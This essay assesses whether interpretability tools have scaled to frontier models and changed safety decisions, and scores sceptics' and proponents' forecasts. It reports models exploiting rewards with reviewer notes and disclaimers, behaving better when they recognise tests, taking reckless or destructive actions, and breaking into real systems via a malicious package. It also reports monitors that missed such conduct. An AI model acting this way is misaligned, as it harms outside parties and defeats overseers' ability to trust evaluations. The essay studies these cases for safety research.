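Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked at five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. They searched the NLA explanations for names of languages and found that the model represented the new language well before writing in it. The Russian example mentioned vodka, which could have prompted the switch, but the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

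Proving that the discovery of bad data changed the training would require a record that somebody removed or repaired the examples, and a test showing that the switching then stopped. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the behaviour in early versions of the model, which is consistent with a repair but also with later training that suppressed the switching without fixing the data.

The case is also weak on the counterfactual test. Anthropic got the idea of where to look from the NLAs, but would probably have found the fault without them, perhaps later. Anyone who saw a Russian answer to an English question would know that something was wrong, and a search of the training data for answers in a different language from their prompts might well have turned up the same examples.

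### The Mythos system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, from April, contains a lot of interpretability work. Staff used SAE features to flag training transcripts, and the card also includes a new estimate of how often the model considered that it might be in a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of the card, reports that activations suggested this in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural suite.

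The two largest known decisions about this model had causes other than interpretability findings. Anthropic at first withheld it from the public because, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos*, it could find exploitable flaws in essentially all major software. Earlier, in February, the company had discarded three days of reinforcement learning on the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the model had begun to leave notes for "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was piling on disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. People could see both habits in what the model wrote. If the SAE features had flagged the same transcripts first, that would be a strong case for interpretability, but establishing it would require dated logs.

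The next card, for Claude Mythos 5, reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals. According to Anthropic's interpretability analyses, the model was aware that these actions were transgressive while it took them, which makes carelessness a less likely explanation. The finding did not stop the release. In July, Anthropic discovered that the model had attacked real systems during one of its cybersecurity evaluations, and it later conceded that its pre-release auditing had not warned it of misalignment this severe. The interpretability finding pointed to roughly the right problem, but there is no public record of it changing anything. The finding may have been too vague, or Anthropic may have given it too little weight.

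In November, a judge scored each audit transcript of Claude Mythos 5.2 from 1 to 10 using readouts from the model's internals. A score of 6 or more means the readouts connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 29% for Mythos Preview isn't comparable because it counted something weaker. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that the card hardly estimates how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This is a serious gap. If the model behaved better in those transcripts because it noticed the test, the audit overstated how well it behaves, and a reader can't tell by how much. With Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had at least measured what happened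 when it suppressed the awareness.

A reader also can't tell what part the 43% played in the release. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's risk ratings are "ultimately" a matter of vibes, in that the company gathers a lot of data and then makes an overall judgement. Mowshowitz thinks most of these decisions are good, and tentatively agrees that the risk of misalignment is low. Anthropic made a similar admission about one threshold in February 2026, when it wrote that ruling out dangerous research abilities in its models required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When a decision rests on an overall judgement, even the people who made it may not know whether removing one piece of evidence would have changed it.

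### The incident investigations

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. A later search of about 481 million transcripts confirmed these and a fourth. The same outside partner had built all the evaluations. Each prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

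Anthropic first put this down to an honest mistake, because the model had written again and again that it was in a simulation. In its fuller assessment in September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs from the model's own statements. What a model believed is exactly the sort of thing that interpretability is supposed to reveal. But most of the evidence came from elsewhere:

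- The researchers restarted the model from points in the transcript after editing what it had seen. Clearer signs of a real environment made it likelier to admit that it might do harm, but hardly changed its actions. It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- Fresh copies of the model, shown single outputs from the incident without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognise them as coming from a real system.
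- Under questioning, the model admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers.
- Interpretability analyses "weakly suggested" that some of its statements were inconsistent with its internal state or more confident than it.

The first two results would support the new conclusion without the last. That makes the internal evidence corroboration, and weak corroboration at that.

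By 31 August, Anthropic had paused and hardened its cyber evaluations, paused its higher-risk training environments and built new monitors. The announcement of these changes described the interpretability analysis as still under way, so they can't have depended on its findings. Anthropic also raised its rating of misalignment risk from very low to low, which its card for Mythos 5.1 attributes to greater uncertainty after the incident disclosures.

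### Monitors in production

Activation monitors are the clearest case where using a model's internals has changed what companies do. Lindsey wrote in December 2026, when announcing new priorities for Anthropic's interpretability team, that tools which translate activations into text are becoming the basis of monitors the company runs in production. He added that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that their work had informed probes against misuse in public versions of Gemini. The probes worked best for the compute they used when the researchers combined them with a language model that judges the text.

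Without probes, both companies would still have monitored their models, but with classifiers that read text, which need more computing for each conversation. So the internal evidence changed how they monitor, and probably how much they can monitor. That satisfies the decision reading if probes count as interpretability. Under the narrow definition, only Anthropic's text tools might qualify, and the case for them is weak.

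### A release that behavioural tests stopped

OpenAI publicly justified shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, with evidence about the model's behaviour. Reuters reported in September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to OpenAI's safety chief Saachi Jain. The reported problems were more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks, neither of which involves activations. OpenAI's researchers may have looked at the model's internals too, but nothing on record suggests that the company needed that evidence to make its decision.

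The cases then fall on the list as follows.

| Case | Highest grade reached | Would the decision have been the same without internal evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, test awareness | Corroboration | Probably, since the release went ahead, but with much less reason for confidence |
| Opus 4.6, Russian replies | Training change, if Anthropic repaired the data | Probably, but later |
| Mythos Preview, training rollback | Training change | Yes, on the reasons given |
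| Mythos Preview, restricted release | Release decision | Yes |
| Mythos 5, knowing recklessness | Corroboration | Yes, since it went ahead |
| Mythos 5.2, test awareness | Mention | Impossible to tell |
| 2026 incident investigation | Corroboration | Yes |
| Activation monitors at Anthropic and Google | Production monitor | No, though other monitors would have taken their place |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Release decision | Yes, on the reasons given |

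In the rows where a company held a model back or threw away training, the stated reason was something the model did or could do. No published case shows a company stopping a frontier release because of evidence from the model's internals.

### What company policy requires

A company could make internal evidence matter by requiring it. The table of thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, comes closest to such a requirement in the row for models that could automate the work of large research teams, where the company plans alignment assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability". Its industry-wide recommendations, in the next column, call for evidence that models lack the propensity to deceive or sabotage, but don't name a method.

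The plan is weaker than it sounds, because that column only summarises commitments made elsewhere, largely in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that the policy explicitly says are not hard commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's commitment at this threshold is to pursue the relevant Roadmap goals. Anthropic also decided in November that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger its threat model for automated AI research. Mowshowitz disputes that decision, citing an estimate by the evaluator METR that AI already speeds up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9.

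An earlier version of the Roadmap set a goal close to the counterfactual test. In the February 2026 version, preserved in Anthropic's *Previous goals* archive, the company aimed for its use of interpretability to produce "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone" by 1 October. Anthropic had high confidence in the rest of the goal but only moderate confidence in this part, and warned that interpretability work on a new model might take longer than the time before release. A finding that arrives after release can lead the company to restrict or withdraw a model, but it can't have informed the decision to release it.

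On 19 October the company retired the goal. In its closing note, it said that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all recent system cards included interpretability evidence. The second claim shows only that the evidence was mentioned, and the company didn't say in the note whether it had added anything to behavioural methods. Anthropic's current goals cover security, safeguards, internal monitoring and policy, and none of them concerns interpretability. The company says it is reconsidering which alignment goals are most effective.

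Internal evidence also has a limited place in Anthropic's formal case for safety. The company's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides the argument about misalignment into eight claims. The alignment assessment, which includes interpretability, most directly supports the third, that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. That claim also rests on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately flawed training, and an examination of how the company trained the current models. The report lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

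### Whether evidence of misalignment has to be behavioural

Some safety researchers think this pattern will last. Suppose a probe for deception fires more often when a model gets a fake chance to escape, but nobody can get the model to do anything wrong. To act on this, executives would have to give up a valuable product, trusting a few specialists whose method they can't check. Anyone reluctant to act could blame the tool, and that suspicion would be reasonable given how often NLAs invent details. These researchers conclude that evidence strong enough to force a costly decision must eventually rest on behaviour that many people can understand. They expect this to hold even for a well-validated tool, and they don't promise that behavioural evidence will be enough.

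Under this argument, interpretability can still help find inputs on which a model misbehaves, so that people are persuaded by seeing the misbehaviour itself. It can also help explain misbehaviour already observed. Nanda gives the example of a model that puts a security hole in important monitoring code. The model might be sabotaging its overseers or might just be confused, and a company is unlikely to respond properly until somebody makes a rigorous case for either explanation.

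Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects more from internal evidence. He has argued that people remain divided about AI deception partly because nobody has caught a model "red-handed" thinking deceitful thoughts, which implies that seeing such thoughts would persuade them. Medicine offers some support for this, since doctors act on abnormal brain recordings in patients without outward symptoms when many earlier cases have tied the pattern to disease. People could come to trust a deception probe in the same way if it repeatedly fired before misbehaviour that they then observed, and rarely at other times. But that would take many confirmed cases in production models, and so far the tools are too new and the cases too few.

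The better reply is that behavioural evidence is itself losing value. Let $a$ be the chance that a misaligned model recognises a test and behaves well because of it, and $d$ the chance that the test exposes a misaligned model that doesn't recognise it. Then

$$P(\text{clean result} \mid \text{misaligned}) = a + (1-a)(1-d)$$

If an aligned model always passes, a clean result multiplies the odds of misalignment by this number. With $d = 0.9$, it lowers the odds by 90% if the model never notices tests, by 45% if it notices half of the time, and by 9% if it notices nine times in ten. Running more tests helps less than one might hope, because a model that recognizes one test will probably recognize similar ones.

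The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise with internet access deliberately left on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but in October 2026 Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether this was because of improved training or because the models noticed they were being evaluated, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports. More tests of the same kind can't settle the dispute, since both explanations predict good behaviour.

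Anthropic had run into the same problem in September. In a simulation of the earlier incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took the action only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. It is still unknown whether they would hold back in a real environment.

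Reading a model's reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem, because models don't write down everything that influences them, and what they write can mislead. Anthropic tested a new set of monitors that read written reasoning for signs of sabotage and extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated talk of a simulation led them to treat the situation as a simulation too.

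These two positions can be combined. With Sonnet 4.5, researchers used an internal tool to suppress the awareness, then watched what the model did. This produced behavioural evidence that an executive can understand without knowing what an activation is. But steering alters the model, so a sceptic can say the alteration caused any misbehaviour. Comparing the results with those from random vectors of the same size would help to answer that objection. For a company that wants internal evidence to count in a release decision, this approach is probably more promising than asking people to trust a readout alone.

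### Companies as their own witnesses

Nearly every case here rests on a company's account of its own decisions, and most come from Anthropic. Other developers may use internal evidence just as much but publish less about it. Anthropic has reasons to present its interpretability work as useful, because it pays for a large team and says publicly that the work matters for safety. It also has reasons to leave out internal findings that it overruled. The published Roadmap is redacted, and only staff, the board and the company's oversight trust see the full version.

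Some of the record runs against Anthropic's interests, which makes it more believable. The company corrected its July account of what Mythos 5 believed, called its own interpretability results weak, and described a training rollback that no outsider would have noticed. But outsiders still can't check why the company released a model.

Independent investigators could better establish whether a finding changed a safety decision. AISI published its own report on the October case, and METR has an agreement with Anthropic to study the other four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. It could therefore ask the people involved when they learned of each internal finding and what they had planned to do before then.

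## Scoring a claim on which sceptics and proponents disagree

Even if investigators could reconstruct every decision a company made, informed people would still disagree about whether interpretability has scaled, because they mean different things by "scaled". A judge has to establish what each person claimed before deciding who was right.

### What the sceptics say

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that neural networks are complex systems, with huge numbers of weakly interacting components. Scientists rarely explain such systems part by part. Meteorologists don't track single molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. People often can't explain their own choices, such as why they took one parking space and not the one beside it. Hendrycks and Hiscott therefore doubt that a model's reasoning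 consists of steps a person could follow.

The analogies are only suggestive. Nobody can record every molecule in the atmosphere, but researchers can record every activation in a network, change any of them and run the network again.

A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind fills perhaps a kilobyte. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could compress a model's behaviour by a factor of a billion, because if that were possible, the model itself could probably be far smaller. They add that compression loses the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

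An explanation doesn't need to fit in a kilobyte to cover a model. Some sceptics would count an explanation a thousand times shorter than the model as a very ambitious success. For a model with a trillion parameters, that would still be at least 200,000 pages. Nobody could read that much, but people could use other models to search it. The point about rare cases is harder to answer, since even a very long explanation can leave them out.

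The essay also lists past disappointments. In 2020, researchers found that saliency maps, which are meant to show the parts of an image that mattered to a model, barely changed when they randomised some of the model's layers. In 2021, others found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used a different dataset. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* responds with a list of returns, including an image classifier that two researchers improved in 2013 by studying its internals, and newer designs that drew on discoveries about attention heads. These cases count against the claim as worded, but they are improvements in model performance, and none is a safety decision.

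Hendrycks and Hiscott rely on the coverage reading when they argue from complexity, and on something close to the decision reading when they argue from the track record. They don't rely on the running reading. They concede that the methods ran when they describe the Chinchilla study as a months-long effort that gave only a partial explanation.

The 2023 dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* makes the coverage argument more precise. Its sceptics proposed that an explanation of a large model should account for about 99% of the model's performance, because they considered a partial explanation equivalent to a weaker model. By their rough estimate, an explanation that recovers less than 98% of GPT-4's performance, measured against a crude table of word frequencies, is no better than GPT-3.5. It might therefore explain only things that GPT-3.5 could already do, and miss whatever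 makes GPT-4 more dangerous.

The defender in that dialogue found this "a compelling point" but didn't accept the threshold. The defender argued that GPT-4 may differ from GPT-3.5 mainly in a few places where it gets something right that the older model gets wrong, and that researchers could study those places directly. Explaining an important part, or just the gist, might be useful. But the defender conceded that listing every feature in a model to prove that none is for deception would need something like 99.9%.

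That disagreement matters more than any particular percentage. The sceptics' threshold is about right if safety requires proving that something is absent, but a method that explains very little can still help if safety only requires finding some of the problems.

### What the proponents say

Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) is the best-known case for optimism. Amodei hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan of a finished model that would probably reveal a wide range of problems, such as a tendency to deceive, a desire for power or a vulnerability to jailbreaks. Developers would treat the problem and scan again. Amodei would "bet strongly" on reaching this within 5 to 10 years, and says Anthropic aims to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

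This claim belongs to the decision reading. Amodei separates it from coverage by asking readers to imagine that researchers had identified every concept and circuit in a model, and then asking "So what?" He answers that a gap would remain between the theory and its practical use, which experiments such as auditing games might help close. But his scan needs more coverage than he suggests, because it can't leave large parts of the model undescribed if it is to find problems nobody has thought of.

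Templeton and colleagues, whose Sonnet results Amodei cites, claimed less than he does. They support the claim on the running reading but are cautious on the other two, so a sceptic who quotes their caveats is agreeing with them.

Cammarata makes one of the few recent claims of broad coverage, though only of neurons, and labels the whole essay a working hypothesis.

### Running results answered with coverage shortfalls

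Two exchanges show how the sides fail to address each other's points. In the 2023 dialogue, the defender mentioned induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, so that after "A B" and then another "A" they predict "B". Researchers had found heads that behave like this in models of up to 13 billion parameters. To the defender, this showed that models have real structure that people can understand and that recurs across models.

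A sceptic answered that "they do induction" might be less than 1% of an explanation of those heads. The defender asked what the 1% measured. The sceptic thought that replacing a head with a short program that does strict induction would recover 10–20% of the head's contribution, and another participant said this fitted the group's own experiments. The 1% came from the sceptic's preferred measure, the proportion of what is going on that the explanation accounts for. Both sides could accept all of this without changing their opinions, because the defender had claimed only that the structure exists.

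The defender then offered a better case, an attention head in GPT-2 small that stops the model from repeating earlier words. An explanation of that head recovered 77% of its effect on all kinds of text, and a more specific version of the explanation recovered 30–40%. The sceptics replied that they wanted "many nines of reliability".

In the second exchange, between the two 2025 essays, Amodei reported that Anthropic had mapped features in models of all sizes, including state-of-the-art ones, and found more than 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet. A month later, Hendrycks and Hiscott answered that sparse autoencoders had proved hard to make reliable, perhaps because some concepts are spread too widely across the network, or because the model doesn't work with neat human concepts at all.

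Amodei had already conceded much of this. He estimates that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so 30 million would be about 3% of them. The true share is probably closer to 1%, because the 30 million appears to include the many dead features in the largest dictionary.

People who build these tools often accept the coverage objection too. Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's autoencoder work on GPT-4, largely agreed with Bushnaq about how much training compute a model effectively loses when it runs on the reconstructions. Bushnaq argued that the way papers report this damage hides how serious it is. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, but both appear as an increase of 0.5 on a linear scale.

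### Two teams change course

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced a move from full reverse engineering to work with near-term uses in safety. Anthropic's team announced a similar move on 3 December 2026.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team expresses disappointment and describes near-complete reverse engineering as still far out of reach. The paper lists obstacles. Autoencoders leave a large error that shows no sign of going away. Models compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes experiments harder to interpret. Modern models also write long chains of reasoning and use tools, so there is much more to explain than one pass through the network.

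Another reason was that models had begun to do things worth investigating, such as recognising tests and exploiting flaws in their rewards. The team's favourite example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model's measured rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8% once researchers partly suppressed its awareness of being tested. To do this, they needed only a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

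The team concedes that it has given up on complete reverse engineering "in a strictly technical sense", but it thinks safety doesn't require it. It can't rule out that the ambitious project would work with enough time and money, and wants it to remain one bet among several, judged by success on practical tasks and not by reconstruction error. Its members disagree about how much undirected research to do.

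Lindsey, at Anthropic, acknowledges that fully explaining a model has proved difficult, but mainly argues that safety work now needs interpretability. Claude models have attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These are good reasons to want better tools, but they don't show that existing tools meet the need. In Anthropic's own investigation of its 2026 incidents, the evidence from the models' internals was weak.

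A sceptic can fairly call both changes a defeat on coverage. The two teams had the staff, the computing power and access to frontier models, and neither now expects a full explanation soon enough to organise its work around one. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a long-standing critic called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". (The comment links to the 2025 essay as the writer's own, so this was presumably Hendrycks.)

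A proponent can just as fairly point to the decision reading. Anthropic used interpretability to show that its tests of Sonnet 4.5 were misleading, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs in the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. Moving a research team closer to a company's products usually suggests that the team's methods are useful. But a new priority is evidence only of what the team expects to be useful, and it takes an actual decision to show that the team was right.

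It is unclear who should get credit for the Sonnet 4.5 result, because the most persuasive success of the new approach is also a success for the method that the sceptics Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer. They recommend representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses those patterns, as a steering vector does. The DeepMind team also says that the project used a model's internals but was not mechanistic interpretability.

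Some people who favour ambitious research don't accept the trade. One commenter complained that Newton and Darwin could not have named the uses of their theories in advance, and that "everyone sure seems to have given up". Another replied that most progress comes from modest steps. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the two goals can't be pursued in parallel. Interpretability takes a lot of resources, and if researchers compare it only with less demanding tools that ignore a model's internals, the projects that survive will be those that improved a score, whether or not they produced any understanding. If that is right, success on the decision reading could make success on coverage less likely.

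The two announcements also share some of their reasoning, so they are not independent verdicts on full reverse engineering. DeepMind's team built its case around work by Lindsey's team and thanks Lindsey for comments on the draft.

### Turning a statement into a question with an answer

Most statements about scaling are too vague to score as they stand. A scorer can usually fix this in six steps:

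1. Copy the exact words and the date from the original, along with the surrounding paragraph. Summaries tend to be stronger. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda, says that the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead". The document that Nanda co-wrote says his team can't rule it out.
2. Decide what kind of statement it is. A forecast says what will happen, a goal says what somebody will try to do, and a recommendation says what others should do. Only a forecast can earn a forecasting score.
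3. Fill in the method, the model, the threshold and the deadline. Mark which of these the speaker supplied and which the scorer had to add.
4. Work out which reading the speaker's argument needs. Imagine that a method runs on a frontier model but achieves nothing else. If the speaker's conclusion would survive, the claim was not about running.
5. Answer the question separately for each reading, publish all three answers, and count only the one from step 4 towards the speaker's record.
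6. If the speaker gave no probability, ask for one or leave the claim unscored. Readers differ too much about what a word like "unlikely" means.

The scorer should finish the first four steps before looking at recent results. It also helps to show the completed steps to a sceptic and a proponent, since people object more honestly to a threshold when they don't yet know which side it favours.

Most of the disagreement comes from step 3. If a team fully explains a 2026 frontier model in 2029, for example, the verdict depends on whether the scorer wrote down the 2026 frontier or the 2029 one. By 2029, the old model may be no harder to explain than GPT-2 is now.

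### Why "never" is hard to score

A single success would refute the claim that no method will ever explain most of what a frontier model computes, but no number of failures can confirm it, because someone could still succeed later.

Failures do count as evidence, though. Suppose you start with an even chance that a method will succeed within ten years, and think each of those years equally likely. After five years without success, half of the chance of success has been used up. What remains is

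$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.50} = \frac{1}{3}$$

After nine years it is about 9%, and it reaches zero only when the tenth year ends. Without a deadline, it would never reach zero.

Forecasts without a deadline are unfair to sceptics. If a sceptic gives a 5% chance that interpretability will ever succeed, a scorer can resolve that forecast only if interpretability succeeds, which counts against the sceptic. The sceptic may be right for thirty years and get no credit. Proponents who say that interpretability will succeed "eventually" benefit, since nobody can ever prove them wrong. A deadline solves both problems because a scorer can then resolve the forecast whether or not interpretability succeeds. Amodei deserves credit for setting one, because if the bet fails, people will be able to say so in 2035.

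### Two sceptical statements, scored

On 15 May 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote that much work on small models "might not scale reliably to state-of-the-art AIs". They specified the model and, roughly, the method, which is mechanistic interpretability. They define this as finding the particular neurons and circuits behind a task, and they include sparse autoencoders but not representation engineering. They gave no deadline and no threshold beyond the word "reliably". A scorer could set the deadline at the end of 2026 and take "reliably" to mean that the method explains more than half of a random sample of behaviours.

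| Reading | What would count against the sceptics | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Running | The method gives readable output on a frontier model | It has happened, most clearly on Claude Mythos Preview |
| Coverage | The method explains more than half of a random sample of a frontier model's behaviours | Nobody has published such a result |
| Decision | A finding from the method changes a safety decision about a frontier model | Arguable, with no clear case on the public record |

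The sceptics' argument doesn't depend on the first row, though a proponent might cite it as a refutation. They wrote the sentence to introduce the Chinchilla study, and their complaint was about labour and completeness. The coverage row is therefore the one that matters, and the sceptics are ahead on it with less than a month left.

The score in the decision row depends on how lenient the scorer is. Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features to scan Mythos Preview's training transcripts, and a lenient scorer could count that as a change in what the company monitors. Google's use of linear probes in production is a clearer change, but Hendrycks and Hiscott never said that probes would fail.

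The statement still can't be scored numerically, because "might not" is compatible with either outcome and the authors attached no probability to it. Later in the essay they write that "we should assume it will not work out", which sounds firmer but is advice about strategy. Somebody who gave interpretability a 30% chance of success could sensibly plan for its failure, just as people with a 30% chance of losing their job save money.

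The other example comes from the 2023 dialogue and, oddly, from the defender. The sceptics wanted explanations to reach about 99%, and the defender would be "pretty surprised" if a sparse autoencoder reached that level of precision. The claim has a clear method and a numerical threshold but no deadline, so the scorer again has to add one. The natural model to use is GPT-4, which the two sides were discussing.

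OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss within a year of the forecast, but that figure should not be compared with the forecast's 99% threshold. It is measured against zeroed activations, a lenient baseline, and the participants had a better one in mind, a table of word frequencies. They chose 99% to stay well above the level of GPT-3.5. The measure that fits this reason is compute-equivalent loss, on which the same autoencoder scored only 10%. The forecast was therefore not close to failing, and the scorer can tell this without relying on the defender's surprise. When two measures are both percentages, the scorer should check why the speaker chose the threshold to decide which one applies.

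### A forecast that comes with a number

*Returning to ARC* (2026) is easier to score than either. Its writer has just returned as executive director of the Alignment Research Center, which looks for mechanistic explanations of neural networks and hopes to use them in training. The center has the demanding goal of analysing how GPT-5.6 works and predicting, without running it, how often it will solve random mathematics problems, much as physicists can predict where billiard balls will go.

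The director gives about a 10% chance of achieving the center's most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. Success, as defined in a footnote, requires methods that find explanations automatically and efficiently, work on models trained on real-world data, and answer questions about behaviour that sampling can't. The deadline could cause trouble because it depends on when AI becomes broadly superhuman, and people will argue about when that happened. The director also expects that if the approach fails, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

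A sceptic might give an estimate of ten percent. That may even be too high for the rest of the field, because the director considers ambitious mechanistic interpretability a similar bet that is significantly less likely to succeed. Yet Hendrycks and Hiscott want less money spent on such work, while the director chose to lead it. They disagree about how valuable the work is. By the director's estimate, a few years of the center's work might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%, and few other projects offer that much. Scoring forecasts can't settle this disagreement, because the two sides may agree on the forecast.

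### What is at stake in the score

Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability $p$ that someone gave and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. On average, people score best by giving the probability they really believe.

Suppose a sceptic said in May 2025 that there was a 5% chance of interpretability scaling to frontier models by the end of 2026. On the running reading, it has scaled, so the sceptic gets $(0.05 - 1)^2 = 0.9025$, close to the worst possible score. On the coverage reading, it hasn't, and unless that changes in the last weeks of the year, the sceptic gets $(0.05 - 0)^2 = 0.0025$, which is nearly perfect. The sceptic's knowledge and judgement are the same in both cases, so the difference in scores comes only from how the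 scorer reads the claim.

One such question can also distort a forecaster's whole record. If a forecaster averages 0.10 on nineteen other questions, adding this one makes the average 0.140 or 0.095, depending on how it is resolved. That could easily be the difference between an ordinary forecaster and a good one.

Vague questions also make forecasts less informative. Imagine someone who gives 95% on the running reading, 50% on decisions and 5% on coverage, but doesn't know which of the three the scorer will use. If each is equally likely, the best single answer is the average, 50%, with a certain score of 0.25. Asked three separate questions, the same person expects an average of

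$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.50 \times 0.50 + 0.05 \times 0.95}{3} = 0.115$$

Someone with quite definite opinions about interpretability would look, on the single question, like someone with none.

### Common errors

Both sides make mistakes when they score each other, and several are easy to miss:

- Moving the threshold after the result. A sceptic who doubted in 2023 that autoencoders would run on large commercial models lost that point in 2024, and can't win it back by saying that they cover only one layer. A proponent who promised a full explanation can't collect on a linear probe.
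- Scoring a claim that nobody made. Someone could say that NLAs, which write short descriptions, refute the doubt about kilobyte-long explanations. But Hendrycks and Hiscott were writing about the behaviour of a whole model, not about single activations.
- Treating a goal as a forecast. Anthropic will probably miss its 2027 goal if "by 2027" means the start of the year, since its own interpretability team doesn't yet consider its monitoring tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That says something about the company's progress. Amodei's forecast is the bet on 5 to 10 years, and it remains open.
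- Giving credit for silence. The critic who called DeepMind's change foreseeable mentions having left interpretability out of a list of research problems in 2021. That shows a low opinion of the field, but it doesn't say what would fail or by when.
- Widening a team's decision. Hendrycks and Hiscott open by saying that Google DeepMind had deprioritised mechanistic interpretability in March 2025. By the team's own account in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, what it deprioritised after those results was research on sparse autoencoders. The broader change came in December, so the essay was early rather than entirely wrong.
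- Checking only the famous forecasts. People remember the sceptic who said "never" and the executive who promised a brain scan. A fair comparison needs every forecast that each side made on the subject, including the dull ones that came true.
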